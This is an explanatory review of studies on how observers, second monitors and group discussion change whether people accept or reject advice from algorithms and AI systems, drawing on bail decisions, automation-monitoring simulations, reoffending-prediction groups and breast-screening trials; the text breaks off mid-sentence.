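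Experience doesn't necessarily protect people from the pressure of being observed. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which advertising professionals who were accountable for their decisions sometimes emphasised information their colleagues or clients would find acceptable over the most accurate information. A chapter from the US National Academies on intelligence analysts distinguishes between changing what people say they think and changing how they actually think. We can't tell which has happened from a record of accepted AI recommendations. A doctor might write the AI's recommended dose in her notes because her consultant likes the AI, while privately believing the dose is wrong.

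An observer's views are also hard to hide. Wilkins points out that in most jobs people know whom they answer to, and people who don't know an observer's views can guess them. The workers in Almog's study had never met the specialist and knew that accuracy was the criterion, yet they behaved as if the specialist disliked AI use. A hospital might do better to rotate which senior doctor reviews each doctor's reasons every week, and to have the reviewer ask what evidence the doctor looked at before asking whether she followed the AI.

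Recording a doctor's own answer before she sees the AI's also gives her a position to defend. If she expects somebody to compare her first answer with her last, she may refuse correct advice to avoid admitting a mistake. A hospital could keep the first answer for research and training, and hold her accountable only for the final decision.

### When rejecting the advice needs an excuse

In Almog's experiments, accepting advice was what might need explaining. Many organisations instead ask people to explain why they overrode a system. Observation should raise acceptance there, because a reviewer who agrees with the AI can point to its recommendation if things go wrong.

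Some of the best evidence comes from bail decisions in Kentucky, which Albright (2025) studied in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk of being arrested again or failing to appear in court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the same risk calculation but added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

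Albright analysed about 131,000 cases and compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of the rise may have come from another change in the law, which required judges to consider risk ratings they could previously ignore. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

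Judges already had access to the risk ratings, so the recommendation gave them little new information about a defendant. Albright argues that it gave them reputational cover instead. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the law recommended release. Officials who go against a risk assessment can also be blamed for the outcome. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man killed someone following his release on low bail, which went against the risk assessment.

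Protection from blame is a plausible explanation, but some judges may have followed the recommendation because they took it as an instruction from the legislature, or because agreeing saved them from having to give a reason. Albright varied the AI's advice but not who could see the judges' decisions, so the study's evidence about observers is indirect.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares 17 bail judges who faced reelection in 2017 with 38 who did not, across 38,953 cases in which an algorithm recommended release or detention. The advice system stayed the same, but the election left those facing reelection more exposed to public criticism. Over the whole period, judges released 67% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Just before the election, the judges seeking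 reelection became much more likely to follow advice to detain, and they returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards.

When voters are the observers, a judge can easily guess their opinion. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved well. A judge who fears criticism therefore has a reason to detain more people whatever the algorithm recommends, and when it recommends detention, the decision is easier to defend. The change in judges' decisions looks like a shift in how much risk they would tolerate, and there is no clear sign that they became better at telling good advice from bad.

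Angelova and colleagues found little change in defendants' misconduct before trial and concluded that this kind of scrutiny will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the algorithm recommended detention in only 20% of cases. If judges detained ten more of every 100 defendants it recommended detaining, and four of those ten would otherwise have committed misconduct, the overall misconduct rate would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. That would be hard to detect with 17 judges. More detention also has downsides that the misconduct rate doesn't measure, especially for the six who would not have committed misconduct.

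An election gives judges a reason to accept an algorithm's advice when voters are likely to approve of it, so a judge who follows advice to detain may still ignore advice to release. Following the algorithm more often in this selective way may not improve decisions, even though judges are poor at choosing when to override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

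Judges may reach a decision first and look for support afterwards. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges in pretrial hearings selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions while dealing with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. If a judge decided to detain someone and then cited a high score, the records would show that the judge had accepted the algorithm's advice, even though the score had changed only the judge's explanation.

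## A second person monitoring the same system

A second monitor shares the work of checking an AI's advice, unlike an observer, who judges how the reviewer handles it. Many organisations assign two people to monitor the same automated system so that one can catch what the other misses, which is called human redundancy.

The idea of having a second person monitor the same system comes from engineering. If two components each fail one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, both fail only one time in 100. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that people's failures are not unrelated, because each person knows that someone else is doing the same job.

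Knowing that someone else is monitoring the same system can lead to social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. According to the psychologists Karau and Williams, people work hard on a shared task only if they think their effort will affect a result they care about. One careful person can usually check an automated system completely, so each of two monitors may think their checking adds little.

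Two people's checks can also stop being independent even when neither person is loafing. If two nurses wait for the same alarm, both will miss a problem that doesn't trigger it, however conscientious they are.

Having other people present sometimes improves performance instead. Skitka cites a 1920 experiment by Allport in which 93% of participants came up with more word associations when others were present. But in a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when detecting brief flashes on a screen. Part of the reason for the difference may be whether anyone can tell who did what. According to *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people are more likely to loaf when nobody can identify individual contributions, the task seems unimportant, their partner is good at it, and both people do exactly the same thing.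 Most of those conditions could easily hold when two people monitor a reliable AI system.

### A co-pilot in the flight simulation

Skitka used the simulated flying task again to test whether a partner reduces automation bias. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews. Everyone had the automated aid, which made the same errors for all of them, with six opportunities for each type of error as before. Skitka varied the students' training, whether they had a partner, and whether the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction.

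One randomly chosen student in each crew was the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons and was therefore the reviewer. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for duties such as navigation and radio calls.

Across the whole experiment, the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Having a partner made no significant difference to either.

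Skitka doesn't report separate averages for crews and solo students, so the size of any difference is unknown. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 for both kinds of error. An experiment of this size would probably have detected an average benefit of one fewer omission error per crew from having a partner, but it could easily have missed a benefit half as large.

The result also doesn't show that anyone loafed. As Cymek and colleagues note, the experiment didn't measure how much each student monitored. Some co-pilots may have made less effort, but others may have been busy with the arithmetic or relied on the same aid as the pilot. A co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red zone had to get the pilot to respond before the gauge returned to normal, which took ten seconds in Skitka's earlier experiment with the same task.

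In that earlier experiment, solo students who said the aid let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some students treated the aid as a partner. If so, they could already leave the work to the aid, even without a co-pilot.

Training had a clearer effect than a partner did. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, made 2.59 commission errors on average. Those with normal training, who were told only that they could check the aid's instructions, made 3.84. A third group was told that they must check every instruction and made 3.31, not significantly fewer than the group with normal training. The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect.

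None of the training reduced omission errors. Avoiding these errors requires people to keep watching without a prompt, whereas an instruction from the aid gives them something to check. Even the best-trained group followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) describes a parallel experiment at NASA with professional pilots in two-person crews. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in these crews. But no pilots worked alone in the experiment, so it can't show whether a second pilot helped. Cymek and colleagues cite it as finding no obvious advantage for crews over individuals, but that comparison would have to rest on pilots from other experiments.

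Pilots have good reasons to expect some benefit from a colleague. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, argue that crew members can correct each other's errors, search for information more thoroughly and draw on more knowledge. They also warn that teamwork introduces its own biases.

### Two operators in a simulated chemical plant

In a 2016 study, Cymek and colleagues in Berlin avoided one weakness of the crew experiment by recording each person's checks. The 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated control room, where they did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to replace coolant, and monitored an automated controller.

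The controller made 144 decisions about reaction chambers. For each decision, it displayed a diagnosis, such as a high temperature, and the action it was about to take. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on two readings. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared from the screen, so ignoring a decision amounted to accepting it.

Some participants did all three tasks alone. Others met a partner who would monitor the same decisions at the next workstation, while each remained solely responsible for their own arithmetic and valves. A partition separated the partners, and the researchers told them not to talk. The researchers also explained that only the team's performance would count, and that a decision would count as checked for both partners if either caught an error. The experiment varied whether participants believed they had a partner, and the controller's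 advice was always correct.

| | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| Person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both partners together | 125.00 | 87% |

The paper's text describes these averages as checks per block of 12 decisions, but they can only be totals.

People with a partner made about a quarter fewer full checks than people working alone (p = 0.03). They felt less solely responsible for the monitoring, but they did not report significantly lower motivation or worse performance. A supervisor who relied on their own accounts of their effort might therefore have missed the drop in checking.

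Together, the partners checked about 13 more decisions than one person did alone, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.18). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test, runs from about six fewer checks to 31 more. The second person could have been useless or quite valuable, so the data don't establish the abstract's claim that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person.

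The true uncertainty is probably even greater, because the analysis seems to have counted each pair twice. The published test is based on 36 separate scores, but there were only 36 people, and some of them shared a score with a partner.

Pairs did better in the first two blocks, roughly the first eight minutes of the 48-minute session, but had almost no advantage for most of the remaining time. After those two blocks, people working alone began to check more, perhaps because they had become quicker at the other tasks, while people with partners gradually checked less.

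Because the controller never failed, this experiment measured checking but not the mistakes that result from skipping it. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an earlier experiment with 46 people that did include failures. Participants who believed they had a partner checked less than those working alone and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Loafing was weaker in a third group, who also had a partner but expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report it back to them.

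Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments with the same three arrangements. People who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their combined performance was no better than one person's. People who worked with a partner and expected individual feedback checked about as much as those working alone and found about as many failures. Their teams did better than one person.

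Participants expected this feedback after the experiment, so they couldn't have learned from it while they were working. Expecting it probably helped by making each person accountable for their own checking. Neither experiment appears to have varied how accurate the automation was.

Adding more people could make loafing worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan, who assumed that each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. On that assumption, a second or third person still helps, but a large enough crew can do worse than one person.

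### One check after another

In many workplaces, the second person starts after the first has finished and can see the first person's result. For example, a pharmacist may check a prescription that a doctor has already signed. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in this way. They received no AI advice.

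When the first person made almost no errors, the second person checked less and less. Second checkers therefore missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone. Pairs still did better than a single checker, because a pair catches at least as much as its first member does, provided that the second person doesn't undo correct findings. The pair can lose this advantage if the first person also checks less carefully, perhaps because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

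A person who reviews an AI's output is already a second checker. *Lean back or lean in?* tested this arrangement with a robot called Panda as the first checker and no second human. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. One group saw red marks where the robot had supposedly found a defect, and the other saw none. The robot's marks were right for the first three-quarters of the task, but it missed five defects in the final quarter.

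Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Those working with the robot still examined almost the entire surface of the boards and took their time. They may have looked at the defects but paid less attention to what they saw.

Other explanations are possible. Students without the robot had to find every defect themselves, so they had much more practice by the final quarter. The marks may also have drawn attention away from unmarked parts of the boards. The two groups had also signed up for separately advertised studies, one on working with robots and one on visual inspection, so they may have differed from the start.

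Earlier evidence on robot partners was weaker. In a 2020 experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis asked people to fill gift bags with cotton balls while working alone, with another person or with a robot. Neither kind of partner changed how many bags people filled or how many mistakes they made. But a lapse of attention is harder to notice than slow bag filling, even for the person whose attention lapses.

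If people pay less attention when an AI has gone first, a second person may pay even less, because theirs is the third check. Suppose an AI recommends a dose, a doctor approves it and a pharmacist reviews it. The doctor may rely on the AI's track record, and the pharmacist may rely on both the AI's and the doctor's. The pharmacist may then check the dose least carefully, despite being the last person who could stop it.

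### When a second check helps

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, most of fair quality. None found that two people were better than one at detecting errors. Four of the studies tested proofreading and visual search. Two concerned aviation and three concerned chemical manufacturing, so the review probably includes some of the experiments described above and is not fully independent confirmation.

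This seems to conflict with the results of Cymek's 2018 feedback condition and the 2022 sequential experiment, where pairs outperformed one person. Differences in the experiments' designs can explain much of the conflict.

In two of the earlier Berlin experiments, including the one with 46 people, participants working alone checked almost everything, which left a second person little to add. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. When one person checks 98% of decisions, a perfect partner can add only two percentage points, and an experiment with a few dozen people will rarely detect a gain that small. Finding that pairs do no better than individuals is therefore weaker evidence that a second person doesn't help when the individuals were almost perfect. A ceiling effect can't explain the 2016 result, because people working alone skipped more than a fifth of the full checks.

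Individual feedback is the best-supported remedy for loafing, and it fits the explanation that people try less hard when their own effort won't be noticed. But an organisation has to decide what to measure. Real AI errors may be too rare to show who is good at catching them. An organisation could instead record whether each person opened the chart or clicked on the readings, but feedback on clicks could lead people to click more without paying more attention. The students in the circuit board experiment uncovered nearly everything and still missed defects. In the Berlin control room, however, people who expected feedback did find more failures.

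In a blind double-check, the second person reaches a conclusion without seeing the first person's, while in an open one they see it from the start. Blinding stops the second person from copying the answer and from gradually learning that the first person is almost always right. But it doesn't make them feel that their own effort matters. The partners in the 2016 experiment loafed even though they couldn't see each other's checks.

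Hiding only the colleague's answer may not be enough, because two people who both see the AI's recommendation can still copy it, like the colleagues in the X-ray example. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for hiding the AI's answer too. It reports a test on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's leading answers made people more accurate when the AI was right but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. The test did not include a second person.

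For a high-risk dose, a hospital could ask the second doctor to work out a dose from the chart before seeing the AI's recommendation or the first doctor's decision. This takes longer than looking over an approved prescription. The two doctors will also sometimes disagree even when neither has made an error, and someone then has to settle the disagreement. Quickly looking over the approved prescription avoids both problems, but mainly because the second doctor does less.

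Another approach is to give the two people different jobs. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu suggest that pilots could check each other's reasoning, for example by asking whether a colleague has looked for information that contradicts the initial diagnosis. Each person's contribution would then be distinct, which should discourage loafing. They did not test the idea with crews. But a pilot who spends more time questioning a colleague has less time to watch the gauges, and a problem that neither of them sees won't come up in the conversation.

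The length of the task could affect how much a partner helps. A ten-minute experiment might have found a clear benefit where the 48-minute one found little. Cymek and colleagues suggest testing whether the decline continues over longer periods. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports that the researchers behind the circuit board experiment expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. They add that participants in a laboratory know someone is watching, which should make them loaf less than at work.

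That prediction is plausible, but people working alone also get tired. If they become worse at monitoring faster than pairs do, the gap between them could shrink over an eight-hour shift. A nurse watching a real infusion pump may also be less inclined than a student in a simulation to leave the checking to a colleague, because the stakes are higher.

### From simple aids to modern AI

The automated aids in the flight and chemical plant simulations were simple, with scripted messages about a few instruments. Participants could also check for certain whether a message was right. The students knew their gauges were always accurate, and the people in the Berlin control room needed only two clicks to see the relevant readings.

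Checking a modern AI system's output can be much harder. If an AI writes a 2,000-line program or a long summary of a patient's history, a reviewer may need hours to verify it and may have no fully reliable source to check it against. Reviewers are more tempted to leave a check to somebody else when it takes more work. A persuasive but wrong explanation could also mislead both reviewers in the same way, even if neither loafs.

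Difficult outputs, however, give a second person more to contribute. Two people looking at one gauge see the same number, but a security specialist and a database engineer reading the same program may notice different faults. Ceiling effects should also matter less, because one person is unlikely to find every error. The Berlin results may therefore understate the value of a second reviewer with different expertise, but still be a good guide to how people behave when they share a routine check.

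Researchers have not kept pace with these changes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how developers supervise AI agents that write software, finds significant gaps in the evidence on human oversight. Most of the work it describes consists of frameworks and theories or of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. The flight simulation is also still cited outside aviation. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI in hiring, cites the simulation's comparison of crews and individuals when it concludes that team decisions are not a suitable way to reduce automation bias. A simulation with students monitoring gauges is limited support for that conclusion, especially since a co-pilot had only seconds to speak and a hiring panel can discuss a candidate for an hour.

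Some organisations may have a second person monitor an AI before anyone has tested this arrangement with that AI. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes that two people independently supervise an AI's critique of a scientific paper, while an AI supervises two reviews written by humans. Compared with four human reviews, this replaces two reviews with two rounds of supervision, which saves reviewers time if supervising a critique takes less work than writing a review.

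The proposal does not test how well the supervisors would check the AI's critiques. Each might reasonably assume that the other had read the paper closely, especially if the editor saw only their joint verdict. Some of the time saved could then come from both of them skipping the same checks. An editor could test for this by adding a false criticism to some of the AI's critiques and recording whether each supervisor caught it on their own.

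## Groups that decide together with AI advice

Members of a parole board or hiring panel have to settle on one answer, so they give each other their reasons, whereas two people who monitor the same system may never discuss what they see. A member who disagrees must persuade the others, give in or delay the decision. The group as a whole accepts or rejects the AI's recommendation, so no single member is the reviewer. The group can also use the recommendation to end an argument, which a person deciding alone never needs to do.

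### Predicting reoffending alone and in groups

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups in a preregistered experiment. The participants, 326 US online workers, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and number of earlier crimes, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm that several US states have used.

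Everyone first practised alone and learned after each prediction whether they and COMPAS had been right. Then 93 people judged six more defendants alone, while 233 did so in groups. Each group started with three members, but dropouts left 49 groups of three and 43 of two. Members talked in a chatroom using animal avatars and could not move on until they all chose the same answer. Each correct answer earned every member 40 cents.

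Individuals and groups both saw COMPAS's prediction from the start, so the experiment varied only whether people decided alone or together. The assignment was not perfectly random, because 22 of the 93 individuals had been meant to join a group that never formed.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Accepted right advice | 63% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 53% | 68% |
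| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed COMPAS significantly more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they underrelied on it less and overrelied on it more. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.45). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test, runs from groups being about four points less accurate to nine points more accurate.

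The extra acceptance made so little difference partly because COMPAS was right about 57% of the defendants in the pool. Accepting 13 points more of its correct advice should have raised groups' accuracy by about 7.4 points, and accepting 15 points more of its wrong advice should have lowered it by 6.5. If an AI were right 80% of the time and groups changed their behaviour by the same amounts, their accuracy would rise by about seven points. The result shows that groups accept more advice, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do better or worse with a more accurate system.

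Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones. For groups the gap was 1.8 points, even though they relied more than individuals did on an algorithm that wrongly labelled Black defendants as future reoffenders more often than white ones. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on other measures of fairness. Members of groups that rejected wrong advice were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 compared with 3.81 out of 5).

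### Starting from the AI and ending with it

The chat logs are some evidence of how the AI influenced the groups. COMPAS's prediction was always the first message in the chatroom, and many groups began by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Some members cited it to support a view they had formed from the defendant's record. Other groups never mentioned it.

Some groups that couldn't agree followed COMPAS's prediction. In one group of three, a member thought that a 33-year-old who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member, who had been unsure all along, then offered to go along with the others.

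A confident objection could lead a group to reject the AI's advice. In another group, one member thought a case could go either way and noted that COMPAS predicted reoffending. A second disagreed because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the other two went along with that view. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's advice when members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when a member strongly disagrees with it.

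Using COMPAS to break ties could considerably raise how often groups accept its advice. If members formed their opinions independently and each leaned towards COMPAS's answer 60% of the time, as individuals did, a group of three that followed its majority would accept the advice 65% of the time. A pair that let COMPAS settle disagreements would accept it 84% of the time, because it would reject the advice only when both members opposed it (16% of the time). With the experiment's mix of pairs and threes, the average would be 74%, close to the real groups' 73%.

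The same calculation gives 77% for right advice and 65% for wrong advice, compared with the observed 76% and 68%. Majority voting and tiebreaking could therefore explain the whole increase, even if no member persuaded another. But members saw the same facts and probably often agreed, which would make ties rarer. Other causes would then explain more of the increase, such as members who kept reminding the group what COMPAS had predicted.

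Chiang and colleagues also compared group members' thinking styles by measuring how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge had affected each person's predictions in an earlier session. The 13 groups with the most varied styles followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups (p = 0.033). They were not significantly more accurate, so following the AI less often apparently hurt their accuracy about as much as it helped.

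The researchers counted a pair as varied if its members' styles conflicted, but counted a group of three as varied only if each member's style conflicted with both of the others'. The varied groups may therefore have been mostly pairs who often disagreed. If such pairs had regularly used COMPAS as a tiebreaker, they should have followed it more than other groups did, but the varied groups followed it less. The analysis was exploratory and covered 13 groups, so the difference could also be due to chance.

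The participants were anonymous strangers who would never work together again, so they had little reason to seek one another's approval. They were also bad at the task; in a pilot, people who judged the same defendants without an AI were right only 47.5% of the time. A panel of experienced parole officers might need a tiebreaker less often, but its members might find it harder to contradict each other.

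### A language model as devil's advocate

If groups accept too much wrong advice, they could assign someone to argue against it. But people who play devil's advocate often argue half-heartedly for a view they don't hold, and may worry about annoying their colleagues. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead used GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, as the devil's advocate.

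The 350 participants worked in 120 groups of two or three and again predicted whether defendants would reoffend, this time for eight defendants. Each member made a private prediction before seeing an AI's recommendation. The group then discussed the case, members could change their answers, and the majority decided. The researchers had trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier crimes. Its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants in the task and 62.5% of the others.

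All participants worked in groups and received advice from the same AI, but the study varied whether and how a language model acted as devil's advocate. Groups in one condition had no devil's advocate. In the other four, the language model opposed either the AI's recommendation or the group's initial majority, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion.

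Only the advocate that opposed the AI and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), or at most about seven percentage points for a yes-or-no decision. The evidence is weak because the researchers tested four advocates on three outcomes, so one barely significant result could easily be luck.

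No version of the advocate significantly changed how often groups followed wrong advice, which was the problem it was meant to solve. The version that criticised the AI only at the start seems to have made groups accept more of the AI's correct advice (p = 0.06). Groups may have found the criticisms so weak that they became more confident in the AI, but the increase could also be due to chance.

An advocate that objects to every recommendation doesn't show a group which ones are wrong, but it can still help by making members examine the evidence more closely. Groups with the only version that improved decisions wrote about 200 more words than groups without an advocate. However, they rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate, and gave their own performance the lowest rating of any condition. An organisation that judged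 the tool by asking its staff might therefore drop that version.

Some members ignored the advocate once it started repeating itself. A current model would probably argue better, but a persuasive advocate that always opposes the AI could also talk a group out of good advice.

Opposing the group's majority had no clear effect on how groups used the AI. One dissenter greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, but his participants could see the right answer for themselves and needed only some support. Groups predicting reoffending could not be sure of the answer, so an objection without new evidence did little to help them decide.

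*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes that the language model instead present a member's minority opinion as its own, so that the member can disagree without facing pressure from the group. The objection would then come from a member who believed it and might have evidence for it. But in a group of three, the others could often guess whose opinion it was. The group would also find it harder to question the person who held the opinion.

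### Consensus meetings in breast screening

Professionals have made joint decisions with AI advice on a much larger scale in breast screening. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram. If either flags it, a further discussion settles whether to recall the woman. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, added an AI system as a third reader in 2021 and 2022. Radiologists discussed 5,480 flagged cases and recalled 1,348 women.

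AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute led an analysis of these discussions. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 100 cases discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
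| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

Radiologists recalled women about a third as often when only the AI had flagged the mammogram as when only a colleague had, but the women recalled after the AI's flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. When a mammogram had two flags, radiologists also recalled fewer women if one flag came from the AI than if both came from colleagues, but cancer was ten times as common among the women recalled when the AI had flagged the mammogram.

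This looks like underreliance on the AI, but the figures can't prove it. The flags were not assigned at random, and a mammogram flagged only by the AI had already looked normal to two radiologists. If radiologists recall only the most suspicious of the AI's cases, they will find a higher rate of cancer among those women even if they were right to dismiss all the others. According to AuntMinnie, Dembrower's team acknowledged that these mammograms may contain less obvious signs of disease, and planned to check how many of the dismissed women later developed cancer.

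Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, of which 45,602 were usable. They knew which women had developed cancer in the following 39 months. They compared the two original human readers with the first reader plus an AI from Google. Twenty-two specialists, working in pairs, then discussed 8,732 cases that needed a final decision, a step known as arbitration. The study varied whether the second reader was a person or an AI, and the pairs could tell which. Their decisions did not affect any patient's care.

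The AI was promising mainly because it might catch cancers early. The original screening missed cancers in 371 of the women, and doctors found them later, either between screenings or at the next one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Later cancers, out of 371 | Two human readers | One reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
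| Recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |

Adding the AI more than doubled the number of these cancers flagged before arbitration. During arbitration, the pairs kept 41% of those flagged by the two human readers but only 25% of those flagged by a reader and the AI, which eliminated most of the advantage.

The pairs had good reasons to be sceptical of the AI. Among women without cancer, they correctly overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls. Some of its correct recalls were partly lucky. Experts had recorded the location of 84 of the cancers that the AI flagged and a pair dismissed, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. The pairs could also compare a woman's mammogram with her earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse. An unchanged spot is less worrying than a new one, although some of the unchanged spots were cancer.

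Overall, the AI arrangement detected 49.2% of all cancers, including the later ones, compared with 48.0% for two human readers, and it caused slightly fewer false alarms. It needed 53% more arbitrations, but Warren and colleagues still estimate that it would reduce reading time by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

The radiologists were more sceptical of AI advice than the chatroom groups, which readily followed COMPAS. Radiologists can read a mammogram well without help, whereas the online workers had little idea who would reoffend. Also, when only the AI flagged a mammogram in Sweden, two radiologists already disagreed with it, while in a divided chatroom its recommendation could tip the decision. But neither screening study compared group meetings with single radiologists who saw the same AI flag, so it is unclear whether discussion made the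 radiologists more sceptical.

### Who answers first, and who breaks the tie

Letting an AI break ties sounds like handing it the decision, but the result depends on whether people have already seen its answer. Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the two people answer before seeing the AI's answer and the AI breaks ties, the share of correct decisions is

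0.7² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 82.6%

If one person and the AI answer first and the second person breaks ties, as *Beyond AI advice* recommends, the share is exactly the same, because both procedures amount to a majority vote among three independent judges. But the tie-breaking procedure needs the second person in only 38% of cases. In the paper's 10 datasets, that figure ranged from 22% to 49%.

If both people see the AI's answer first and each copies it half the time, the AI influences the decision twice, through their answers and as the tiebreaker. Correct decisions fall to 80.7%, barely better than using the AI alone. The pair corrects only 12% of the AI's errors, compared with 49% when the two people answer independently. A group that wants to use the AI as a tiebreaker should therefore collect its members' answers before showing them the AI's.

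People tend to defend an answer once they have given it. In the datasets, when correct AI advice contradicted a person's first answer, that person switched to it only 34% of the time. A second person who judged the case independently sided with the AI in 71% of these disagreements. The second person was worse at resisting wrong advice, rejecting it 47% of the time compared with 80% for the first person. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so adding the second person still raised accuracy by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

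These second people never knew they were breaking a tie, because the researchers combined answers from people who had worked alone. Nobody had to side with an AI against a colleague. The London pairs knew they were breaking a tie, and they dismissed a larger share of the later cancers when the AI was the second reader. A screening centre could have tiebreakers do their first reading blind, then show them the AI's marks so they can look again for faint signs they may have missed.

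None of these studies varied who spoke first. If members announce their answers one at a time, later speakers may follow earlier ones, especially when a senior colleague begins. Writing the answers down and revealing them together avoids this. If members have to answer in turn, it makes sense for the most junior person to start. Neither precaution helps much if everyone has already read the AI's recommendation, because it can influence them just as a first speaker's answer would.

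A vote also doesn't show how strong each person's evidence is. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which averaging opinions or taking a majority vote usually did better than people who chose between pieces of advice themselves. That supports voting when nobody has special information. When one member knows something the others don't, as the nurse who had noticed the dialysis catheter did, the vote isn't very reliable until the group has heard it. A group could collect written answers, ask whoever is in the minority what they saw, and then take a final vote.

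It is less clear whether the AI's answer should appear before or after that discussion. If members see it first, they can examine its reasons together, but they may stop looking for their own. Waiting until the group has agreed keeps the AI from influencing the discussion, but the group may then be reluctant to reopen a decision that took half an hour to reach. The two reoffending experiments can't settle this because they used different AIs and voting rules, as well as different timing: the first showed the AI's prediction immediately, and the second only after private answers. An experiment could randomly vary when the answer appears and whether groups may use it to break ties, then count how often they accept right and wrong advice under each arrangement.

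## A model of acceptance that includes other people

Nurses, evaluators, superiors and fellow panel members can all affect whether a reviewer accepts AI advice. Experiments measure their influence in stopping rates, switching rates and regret scores, which use different scales. A simple model puts some of these results on one scale and shows which quantities nobody has measured.

### One reviewer with two rates

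The usual model describes a single reviewer who rejects wrong advice with one fixed probability, *w*, and right advice with another, *v*. *Beyond AI advice* uses a version of it for yes-or-no decisions. If the reviewer's own first answer is right with probability *h* and the AI is right with probability *a*, the share of correct final decisions is

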